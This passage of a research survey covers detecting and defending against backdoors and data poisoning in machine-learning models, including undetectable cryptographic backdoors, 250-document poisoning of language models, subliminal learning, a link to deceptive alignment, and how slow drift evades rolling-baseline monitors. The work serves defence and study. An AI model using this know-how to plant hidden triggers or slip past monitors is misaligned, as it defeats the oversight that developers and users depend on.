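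Khaddaj and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the poisoned examples are the only solution to a certain optimization problem. The trigger must be stronger, by a sufficient margin, than any other feature shared by equally many examples, and a simple linear formula must accurately predict how the choice of training examples affects the model's outputs. Solving the problem exactly takes too long and requires knowing how many examples are poisoned, so they used an approximate search, for which they trained 100,000 models per experiment. In eight tests on CIFAR-10, removing the examples that the search scored highest raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 11–76% to 83–85%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 2 to 3 percentage points.

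In one of the eight tests, the strongest-feature assumption failed at first. There were so many poisoned examples that a model trained on even a random half of the data learned the backdoor completely, and adding one more example made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to 0, and the AUROC for separating poisoned from clean examples by strength was only 0.61. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUROC to 0.99. The researchers could diagnose the problem because they had planted the backdoor and knew which examples were poisoned. The method also removes the highest-scoring examples from an unpoisoned dataset, where all of them are legitimate.

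### Detection without assumptions about the attacker

Khaddaj and colleagues argue mainly from examples. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem that supports a similar conclusion. In their setup, a coin flip decides whether an attacker replaces part of a training set, and the detector has to determine whether this happened. The paper also considers a detector that has the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean examples. If this detector fails, then a real one, which usually has only the trained model and some clean examples, fails too.

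The attacker's examples must be very different from clean ones, with a total variation distance of at least 0.999, for example. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible examples, every such detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and attack.

The reason resembles the birthday problem. Suppose all possible images are equally likely in clean data, and the attacker replaces the whole dataset with images from a secret list that contains a random thousandth of them. The distance between the clean and poisoned distributions is 0.999, but without the list, nobody can tell the poisoned dataset from a clean one as long as no image appears twice. Repeats become likely only when the number of examples approaches the square root of the length of the list.

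If the number of possible examples is finite, a large enough dataset makes detection possible. Pichler and colleagues calculate that an error rate of 10% at this distance requires at least 10¹¹⁶ examples for a dataset of small black-and-white images of digits, 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10 photographs, and about 10 for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. Collecting more clean examples for comparison does not change these minimums.

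Pichler and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, and it describes the worst case. Real photographs are far from equally likely, and the researchers acknowledge that detectors can work in specific situations. The theorem rules out a universal detector that would work for any clean data and any attack. A designer who knows both distributions can build the best possible test, but the total variation bound still limits its accuracy. If the attacker replaces ten examples on average, and the replacements come from a distribution at a total variation distance of 0.01 from the clean one, the best test is wrong at least 45% of the time.

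### Backdoors that would take too long to find

The limits so far hold even for a detector with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers have found another kind, where the evidence is present but no efficient algorithm can find it. An algorithm is efficient, in the sense used here, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The bank can test the model's accuracy on its own data, but the company might keep a secret key that lets it change any decision by slightly altering the application. The paper calls such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from one trained honestly.

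They prove that if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that nobody who only queries the model can efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. For two simple types of network, even someone with all the model's weights and its training data can't detect the backdoor. This stronger result assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend this work to modern image classifiers. They show that distinguishing a backdoored model from a clean reference is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables.

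A detector with unlimited time could overcome some obstacles of this kind by solving the underlying hard problem, but not all of them. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that for one class of networks the tampered and honest models are themselves close in total variation, so no amount of computing can reliably separate them.

These attackers control the training procedure or the weights. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison data has less power. If the rule that decides what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, then the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labeled examples can learn it by running the same procedure, so an attacker can't use poisoning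 to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. But the defender needs labeled examples of the trigger, and so must already have found some.

A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, which works if the defender knows how much an attacker can change an input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies how to repair a suspect model by querying it, and finds that for arbitrary data this can't be substantially more efficient than learning a clean model from scratch, so efficient repair also depends on assumptions about the data.

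### A game the defender can win

Deciding whether a model contains a backdoor is harder than deciding whether a particular input triggers one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the easier task as a game. Both players know a class of functions that output 0 or 1 for each input.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
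2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the class. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, but may differ on at most a small share ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender has the function's full description and must say which pair it is.

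Defense is possible because the trigger is drawn at random. If attackers could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and the defender couldn't tell which was which.

It also matters that the attacker has to choose the original function before the trigger is drawn. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, and each function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger first, they could choose an original that answers 1 on the trigger and a backdoored function that answers 1 on some other random input. With either function, the defender would almost always receive a function that answers 1 on a random input, along with an input on which it answers 0, and could only guess. When the attacker has to choose first, the original almost certainly answers 0 on the trigger, so the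 backdoored function has to answer 1 there. The original answers 1 on only one input in a million, so the defender can safely flag an input when the function answers 1 on it.

The trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so the total variation distance between triggers and ordinary inputs is 0, and a monitor that examined only inputs could not tell them apart. The defender can win only by checking whether the function's output on an input fits the rest of its behavior.

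How well this works depends on the *VC dimension* d of the class, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues prove that if the defender has unlimited computing power, its best guaranteed chance of winning is 1 minus a constant multiple of dε, or one half if that is larger. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

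The defender can win by estimating what the original function would have answered. The defender picks about 1/(5ε) random inputs, records the received function's answers, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer on the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with new random inputs and flags the input if the majority prediction differs from the received function's answer. The samples are small enough that, on average, at least four in five contain no input on which the backdoored function differs from the original. They are still large enough for good predictions, because the learning algorithm's error rate is at most d divided by the sample size. With d = 100 and ε of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, each prediction is wrong at most 0.05% of the time, and the defender loses at most about 0.15% of games.

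If ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker can use d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, choose a pattern at random, and change only the answer on the trigger. The other answers then contain no information about the original one.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) compares this game with its own, in which the attacker can choose the inputs but has less control over the model. It also finds that a defense exists for every task with a limited VC dimension, while cryptography makes a defense impossible for some other tasks.

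### Where computation becomes the obstacle

In general, the voting strategy takes exponential time, which makes it impractical for large problems. But if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples, the defender can use it to make the predictions, which makes the whole defense efficient.

The reverse does not hold in general, and for some classes defense is much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and reaches an answer at the end of a branch. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, each tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, and the backdoored tree may differ from the original on fewer than one input in two trillion. An endpoint that takes k tests to reach covers one input in 2^k. The trees can differ on so few inputs only if at least one of them applies more than 20 tests to the trigger. A random input needs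 that many tests less than 0.1% of the time, so the tree that applies them to the trigger is almost certainly the backdoored one. The defender can count the tests and flag any input that needs more than 20.

This defense examines how the function produced its answer, which is also the idea behind *mechanistic anomaly detection*. It is harder to apply to other functions. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with a backdoor triggered by a single input. On random inputs, every part of the formula receives every combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so checking each part for unusual values would find nothing. In an equivalent form of the formula, one part is active on the trigger and almost never on other inputs.

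Efficient defense fails for sufficiently rich classes. Christiano and colleagues consider all logical circuits up to a certain size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. They assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that programs can be scrambled so well that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. An attacker can then change a circuit's answer on one input, and no efficient defender will do noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would still win almost every game, because one input is a far smaller share of all inputs than 1/d.

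Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly when it doesn't. A companion article from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, explains where the analogy fails. The trigger for deception depends on the system's own reasoning rather than a random draw, and retraining a copy may produce the same deception again. However, developers can observe the whole training process, which may make deception easier to detect. Similarly, anyone who had the secret key used to build the scrambled circuit could easily find its backdoor.

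### Which assumptions a monitor can check

Designers can estimate a monitor's false-positive rate from harmless data alone. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all published backdoor defenses skip this step and report results only for models that contain a backdoor.

Tests on known harm can also give a lower limit for the total variation distance. If a detector catches 60% of a large set of harmful sessions and flags 5% of harmless ones, the distance for that kind of harm is about 0.55 or more. But a high score may reflect a quirk of the test data. On one collection of agent runs, Hu and Wang achieved an AUROC of 0.94 using only run length, but the AUROC fell to chance when they matched the lengths of harmful and harmless runs. These tests also can't establish the distance for a kind of harm if nobody has collected examples of it.

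A defender can check Khaddaj and colleagues' linear formula by training models on new subsets of the data and comparing the results with the formula's predictions. But the defender can't verify that the trigger is the strongest feature without knowing which examples are poisoned. Likewise, the VC dimension depends on the type of model, which the defender knows, but ε depends on an original function that the defender doesn't have. The randomness of the trigger is an assumption about the attacker, and no amount of normal data can confirm it.

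A client can sometimes control the training instead of relying on an assumption about the trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers for training and require a proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Producing that proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the approach doesn't suit a client who is also paying for the trainer's expertise in designing the procedure.

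## Experiments on filters that remove outliers from training data

A developer who controls the whole training procedure may still have to train on data from strangers. Much of the text and many of the images AI models learn from come from the public web, where anyone can post a poisoned example. An obvious defense is to remove examples that look unusual and train on the rest.

Researchers had two reasons to expect poisoned examples to be outliers. In early backdoor attacks on image classifiers, the poisoned images had wrong labels, so a plane labeled "bird" differed from the other images with that label. Also, a backdoor works only if the model learns to recognize the trigger, so the trigger should show up clearly in the model's internal features, even if it is a single odd pixel that a person would overlook.

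### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, based a filter on the second idea. Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a new list of numbers, called a *learned representation*. The trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label, so training leads the network to represent it strongly. The poisoned images stood out in one of the network's last layers, although natural variation between images had hidden them in the raw pixels.

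The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, collect the learned representations of the examples with that label and subtract their average from each one.
3. Find the direction in which these centered representations vary the most, called the *top singular vector*.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction: score = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², where R(x) is the example's representation, R̄ the average for its label, and v the top singular vector.
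5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender thinks a label might contain.
6. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

Suppose 95 of 100 images labeled "bird" are clean and have values near 0 along the top direction, while the other five are poisoned and have values near 10. The average is about 0.5, so a clean image at 0 scores 0.25 and a poisoned image at 10 scores 90.25.

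Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. Before filtering, the networks gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of test images with the trigger. The filter removed every poisoned image in 20 of the 36 runs that the paper lists for its main network, and left ten or more in only four. After retraining, the attack's success rate was usually within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The filter did worst in the run where the attack was weakest, leaving 57 of 250 poisoned images. This fits the explanation, because a network that has learned a trigger less well probably represents it less strongly.

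They also merged cats and dogs into a single label, "pets", to see whether more varied clean images would hide the poison. The filter still removed all the poisoned images from that label.

These were impressive results in 2018, but the method has a cost. The defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the procedure removes the same number of examples from each. If the defender allows for 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 per label, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of those are legitimate. It would remove just as many from a dataset with no poison at all. Accuracy on clean test images stayed at about 92% to 93%, though an average like this can hide losses on rare kinds of legitimate image. (Federated learning systems, which train a shared model on many users' devices, face a similar problem if they reject unusual updates.)

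### Why rare poison disappears

In those tests, roughly 5% or 10% of the examples with the attacked label were poisoned. The filter's performance depends heavily on that share, because the filter examines only the direction in which the data vary most.

Let e be the share of examples that are poisoned, and D the distance between the average poisoned example and the average clean one. We can choose units in which the clean data have a variance of 1. Adding the poison moves the overall average toward it by eD, so the clean examples are now centered a distance eD from the overall average, and the poisoned ones a distance (1 − e)D on the other side. The variance that this separation adds is

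(1 − e)(eD)² + e((1 − e)D)² = e(1 − e)D²

For the poison to add more variance than the clean data have naturally, D must be greater than 1/√(e(1 − e)):

| Share of examples that are poisoned | Distance needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 5% | 4.6 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 32 |
| 0.001% | 316 |

This is a rough guide. A smaller distance can be enough if the clean data vary less in the poison's direction than in others. Tran and colleagues' guarantee requires a larger distance of √(6/e) standard deviations, which is about 11 when 5% of the data is poisoned and 775 when 0.001% is.

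An example 10 standard deviations from the average in one direction would be easy to spot by looking along that direction. But if only 0.001% of examples are poisoned, they increase the variance in that direction by just 0.1%, so the filter will use a different direction, along which the poisoned examples may look average.

Sorting by label helps a lot. The 250 poisoned images were about 5% of the images with their label but only 0.5% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, and filtering the whole set at once would require a distance of 14. The text used to pretrain language models (their first and largest stage of training) has no labels to sort by.

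### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Very rare poisoned data matters little unless it can still affect the model. Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Models of every size were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger models were trained on much more text. The researchers also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger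 phrase.

The researchers measured the *perplexity* of the models' text, meaning how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it succeeded at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training.

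For the largest models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. If we treat this as the share of poisoned examples, the formula above requires a distance of about 790 standard deviations. For the smallest models, at 20 tokens per parameter, the share was 0.0035% and the distance about 170. When the number of poisoned documents stays the same, the distance needed grows with the square root of the size of the dataset, so this kind of filter gets weaker as models grow, while the attack does not weaken.

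The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other settings. In the first, a backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The second was *fine-tuning*, which trains a finished model further to adapt it to a purpose. There, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

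Souly and colleagues did not test any filters, and a simple check of text quality might well catch documents that contain long stretches of gibberish. They found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and they did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that commercial models go through. The experiment shows that a model can learn a backdoor from poison far too rare to affect the overall variance of the data, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a finished product.

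### Plentiful poison that filters still missed

Filters have also failed when the training data contained many poisoned images. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, studied triggers that are everyday objects, such as jeans, a chair or a wheel. They searched two large public image collections for photographs in which such an object already appears next to something else, and built datasets from them by changing labels, without editing any images. In the main experiments, a fifth of the training images were poisoned, and the resulting networks gave the attacker's label to about two thirds of the test images with the trigger.

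At that share, the poison needs to be only 2.5 standard deviations away to dominate the variance. Spectral signatures flagged about 65% of the poisoned images, while *activation clustering*, which sorts the learned representations into groups, flagged about 10%. Yet when Wenger and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained the model, the attack's accuracy fell by only about 4%.

The likely reason is that enough poison remained after filtering. If 200 of 1,000 training images are poisoned and a filter finds 65% of them, 70 remain. The result also supports Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that a trigger can be just another feature of the data.

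Poisoned images can also get past an outlier filter when their labels are correct. In a 2020 test on CIFAR-10, the poisoned images had correct labels and only slight changes to their pixels. When an outlier filter removed 500 images, 248 were poisoned, compared with about 200 expected from random removal. When it removed 1,000, 467 were poisoned, compared with about 400 expected.

Attackers can also design poisoned examples to blend in with clean ones and so defeat common filters. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) and *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) both present attacks of this kind.

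### Better settings for the same filter

Some of the disappointing results may come from using the filter badly. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, studied models that write short summaries of computer code. Earlier researchers had mostly reused one standard configuration of spectral signatures for such models. Le and colleagues tried 28 configurations against three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates. A fixed trigger is always the same piece of code, a grammatical one varies at random within a pattern, and an adaptive one depends on the surrounding code. Without a defense, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. These are the success rates after filtering and retraining:

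| Trigger | Poisoned share | Standard configuration | Best configuration found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39% | 14% |

By their count, the standard configuration was suboptimal in six of the nine cases. The filter did best against the rarest poison, which makes sense because the configurations always removed 10% or 15% of the data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, they removed at least ten times as many examples as were poisoned.

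With 1% poison, the most important setting was the number of directions the filter examined. Tran and colleagues used only the top one, but a filter can also score examples along the next few. Configurations that used ten or more directions reduced the attack's success rate to 11% on average, while those that used one to three left it at 98%. This may be because, as the variance calculation suggests, the direction of rare poison is no longer the top one but is still near the top. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions worked slightly better. Examining more directions wouldn't make the method work at 0.00016%, because the poison's direction would be lost among the others.

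Le and colleagues also explain why flagging most of the poison may give so little protection. Researchers usually choose a filter's configuration by its *recall* (or true-positive rate), the share of poisoned examples it removes, because measuring the attack's success means retraining the model each time. Across all the experiments, the rank correlation between recall and actual protection was only 0.31. The correlation was 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean, which makes sense because the retrained model learns only from the remaining data.

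The best configuration depended on the poisoning rate and the trigger, which a real defender would have to guess. Le and colleagues also tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, at a 1% poisoning rate with settings chosen for that rate. Compared with the standard settings, these lowered the attack's success rate from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive trigger and from 100% to 50% for the grammatical trigger, but the rate stayed at 100% for the fixed trigger.

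### Looking at what an example teaches

Other defenders also look for unusual examples but use different features, such as each example's *gradient*. The gradient is computed during training and describes how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that example better. Two images can look alike and still have very different gradients.

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, used this against the same kind of attack as in the 2020 test. They found that when a network trained from scratch, only about 8% of the poisoned images were responsible for the attack's success. The gradients of these images became isolated early in training, resembling neither each other nor the gradients of other images in their class. At regular intervals, the defense picks representative images for each class, matches every other image to the representative with the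 most similar gradient, and drops any representative with no matches.

This reduced the attack's success rate from 45% to about 2% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.0% to 92.5%. A stricter setting reduced the success rate to 0.7%, but accuracy fell to 87%. In the same comparison, spectral signatures reduced the success rate to 10%. A filter that misses a lot of poison can therefore still help if it happens to remove the examples that matter. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about their defense might try to produce poison with clustered gradients. They expect this to be difficult but didn't test it.

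Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, applied gradients to the fine-tuning of language models. Their method scores every example separately, so it doesn't need a cluster of clean examples for comparison. An example's gradient for one layer is a table of numbers, which they break down into 16 main directions with strengths σ₁ to σ₁₆. They divide each strength by the total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and then compute

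score = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

The score is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction, 0.5 if it is spread evenly over four, and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to score higher, because training on them has to make the model respond to the trigger while preserving its normal behavior.

The experiments covered four kinds of attack on four question-answering datasets, using Llama-2-7B with 10% of the examples poisoned. The filter found all the poison and reduced the attacks' success rate to 0% in all 16 combinations. It also removed many clean examples. On one dataset, the reported scores imply that a little under half of the examples it removed were clean, or about 9% of all the clean examples. Losing them did little harm, since the fine-tuned models answered ordinary questions about as well as before. False alarms matter more in a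 live monitor, where each one takes up somebody's time.

The threshold is less certain at low poisoning rates. The method normally places it in the dip between two peaks in the scores, one for clean examples and one for poisoned ones, but uses a fixed value of 0.7 if there is no clear second peak. The lowest poisoning rate Zhao and colleagues tested was 1%, about 6,000 times the share that was enough to poison Souly and colleagues' largest models.

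### Subliminal learning

All these filters assume that at least some poisoned examples differ measurably from clean ones. In 2025, Cloud and others described a case, which they called *subliminal learning*, where no individual example seems wrong. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of cats, generates data unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model trained on that data acquires the trait.

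Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than such numbers and separators, which left 10,000 examples. They fine-tuned a student model on these examples, without the instruction about the animal, and then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favorite animal was, 100 times each.

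With wolves as the animal, the model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before this training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. The effect was strongest when the questions included the same standard introductory text that the student had seen in training. Without that text, wolves appeared in at most 13% of the answers. The effect also depended on *LoRA*, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. It was weak if the add-on was too small or too large, and vanished when the researchers trained all the parameters.

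Cloud and others found that the trait didn't pass between models with different starting points. They also proved that, under certain conditions, learning from a teacher's output moves a student toward the teacher if both began with the same parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the link between an animal and certain numbers is essentially an accident of a particular network, so training on the numbers leads a student back to the animal only if the student has the same links.

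Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. They trained many students with different settings and compared them with control students, which had learned from a teacher without the trait. For each pairing of teacher and student, they counted how many students preferred the animal more strongly than every control did:

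| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

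Transfer between unrelated models is therefore possible but much weaker. Tang and colleagues also observed the effect when they trained all the parameters, contrary to what Nief and colleagues found. Most of Tang's models were far smaller, with 160 million parameters, and hadn't been trained as chatbots, which may explain some of the difference.

One of their experiments suggests why a filter would struggle. They took number sequences from a model without the trait and replaced each number with a random one, drawn independently of its neighbors, so that each number was as common as in the biased teacher's output. Students trained on this data still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another. When the trait is transmitted through number frequencies, no single sequence needs to look unusual, because the difference exists only in the dataset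 as a whole. And if the whole dataset comes from the biased teacher, comparing its examples with each other can't reveal the bias, because the reference population is itself shifted.

### Filters against subliminal poison

A trusted set might solve this problem, since a defender could compare the suspect data with clean data of the same kind. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this and other defenses. It adapted subliminal learning to ordinary questions and answers, so that a model would come to like a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, from text that never mentions it. Unlike the number sequences, this data strongly affected unrelated models. With data from the model Gemma-3 and Reagan as the target, the attack's success rate was 96% for Qwen3-14B and 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 6% for Gemma-4-12B. It was 0% for models trained on clean data.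 *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) attributes such transfer between models to the questions' wide range of topics.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defenses that work on the data. None reliably stopped the attacks, though some were tested on only a few of them. The defenses included spectral signatures and activation clustering, here applied to representations from a separate text model. One filter compared word frequencies with those in a clean version of the same dataset, which is a better reference than any real defender would have. Another filter used an AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. Another defense had a different model rewrite every answer.

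In most of these tests, every example in the dataset was poisoned, which is the worst case for any method that compares examples with each other. The attack depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for trigger phrases. Together, these results suggest that mixing in clean data from other sources would weaken subliminal poison but do little against a backdoor that needs only 250 documents.

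Some newer defenses don't try to find unusual examples. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), one way to prevent subliminal learning is to add to the training examples the instruction that produces the trait. The paper notes that existing prevention methods require the defender to know the trait. Another approach combines several datasets for the same task, so that a trait present in only a minority of them doesn't show in the model's answers. The defender doesn't have to know the trait, but most of the datasets must be clean.

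A defender can also test the finished model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tests models that summarize documents by making small changes to a document's opening sentences, without altering their meaning, and checking how much worse the summary gets. Poisoned models rely too heavily on the opening, so their summaries get much worse. Draganov and colleagues questioned their trained models directly and ran automated audits. These methods sometimes revealed an attack, but they worked less well when the trait appeared only after a trigger.

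## Experiments on baselines that move over time

A filter for training data works on a finished dataset, so its reference population stays the same while it runs. A monitor for a system in use compares new behavior with past behavior, and normal behavior changes. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design AI agents to adapt by refining strategies, choosing new tools and revising plans. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warns companies that run agents in *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* that if they never update the baseline, the monitor will eventually flag every day. The problem predates agents. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites tests at an experimental plant where the normal signals changed so much between two recordings that a detector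 trained on the first was useless on the second.

Many operators therefore use a *rolling baseline*, which they update with recent data, instead of a *fixed baseline*, which they set once. Johns noted the risk that data from attacks also becomes part of the rolling baseline.

### How a moving baseline absorbs drift

Suppose a monitor tracks one number, such as how many emails an agent sends per day, measured in standard deviations from its original average. After each new value x, the baseline b moves 5% of the way toward it:

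new b = b + 0.05 × (x − b)

The monitor raises an alert if x is more than 3 away from b. The agent's behavior now begins to *drift*, or change over time, by 0.14 per step. Each step adds 0.14 to the gap between the agent and its baseline, and each update removes 5% of the gap. The gap levels off at 2.8, where 5% of it equals 0.14, so it never reaches 3. After 100 steps the agent is 14 standard deviations from where it started, and the monitor has raised no alert. A monitor with a fixed baseline raises an alert at step 22, when the total drift reaches 3.08.

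The fastest drift that a monitor with such a baseline can miss is the threshold times the update rate, here 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 per step. Lowering the update rate to 0.01 reduces this limit to 0.03, and the monitor catches the drift of 0.14 at step 24. But it also takes about five times as long to adapt to a legitimate change.

The example ignores random variation. If values scatter around the trend in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about two in five will cross the threshold when the gap is 2.8. A drift of 0.02 per step is much harder to notice because the gap settles at 0.4, and about one value in 180 triggers an alert, compared with one in 330 with no drift. At that rate, the agent takes 700 steps to move the same 14 standard deviations.

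Many monitors also re-estimate the standard deviation as they go, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the baseline is the average and standard deviation of the last 90 days. Once a steady drift has lasted 90 days, it has also increased the standard deviation. The trend alone then puts the newest value at most about 1.75 standard deviations from the average, however fast the drift is. A monitor with a threshold of 3 probably won't catch the drift unless it does so soon after the drift begins.

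### How far someone can push the center

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much damage an attacker can do to a simple monitor of this kind. The monitor computes the center (the average) of n examples and flags anything farther from it than a radius r. When it accepts a new example x, it drops an old one:

new center = center + (x − old example) / n

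Their attacker knows everything about the monitor and can add examples, but can't alter existing ones. The monitor learns only from examples it accepts, and those lie within r of the center. If the dropped example is on average at the center, each new one can move the center by at most r/n. After i examples, the attacker can have moved it by D radii, where

D = i/n with a window of fixed size

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n) if the monitor never drops anything

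With 1,000 examples in the window, moving the center by one radius takes 1,000 malicious examples, and moving it by five takes 5,000. If the monitor starts with 1,000 examples and never discards any, the same shifts take at least 1,718 and about 147,000 malicious examples. Keeping every example protects the monitor because each new one can move the center less than the one before. For the same reason, the monitor hardly adapts to legitimate change, which is the purpose of updating it.

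Kloft and Laskov also tested a rule that drops whichever old example is most similar to the new one, which should preserve variety. In simulations, the center still moved in proportion to the number of malicious examples. When the data had many features, it moved faster than under the simpler rule.

These results assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Usually other people's harmless data arrives too, and it pulls the center back. Let ν be the attacker's share. In units of the radius, the attacker's examples push the center outward by ν/n per step on average, and the harmless ones pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance at

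D = ν / (1 − ν)

On average, the attacker can't move the center past a fixed limit, however long the attack lasts. The limit is about 0.05 radii for a 5% share, 0.25 for a 20% share, and a full radius for a 50% share.

The cap depends on the monitor still accepting harmless examples. As the center moves, some of them may fall outside the radius and stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest holding new data for perhaps a day and measuring the false-positive rate before learning from it. If the rate exceeds a limit α, the operator restores an earlier version and stops the updates. The cap then becomes (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)). With ν at 5% and α at 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053.

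Experiments tested the theory on 2,950 harmless web requests and 20 kinds of attack. An attacker who controlled all the new data could hide any of the attacks with replacement examples numbering at most 35% of the monitor's starting set. When harmless traffic was also arriving, the formula put the share of traffic the attacker needed at between 5.5% and 15.2%, depending on the attack. A simulation of the attack with the highest requirement failed at a 14% share and succeeded at 16%, which matches the formula. However, all 20 kinds of attack were at most 0.18 radii outside the boundary, and hiding one farther out would take a larger share.

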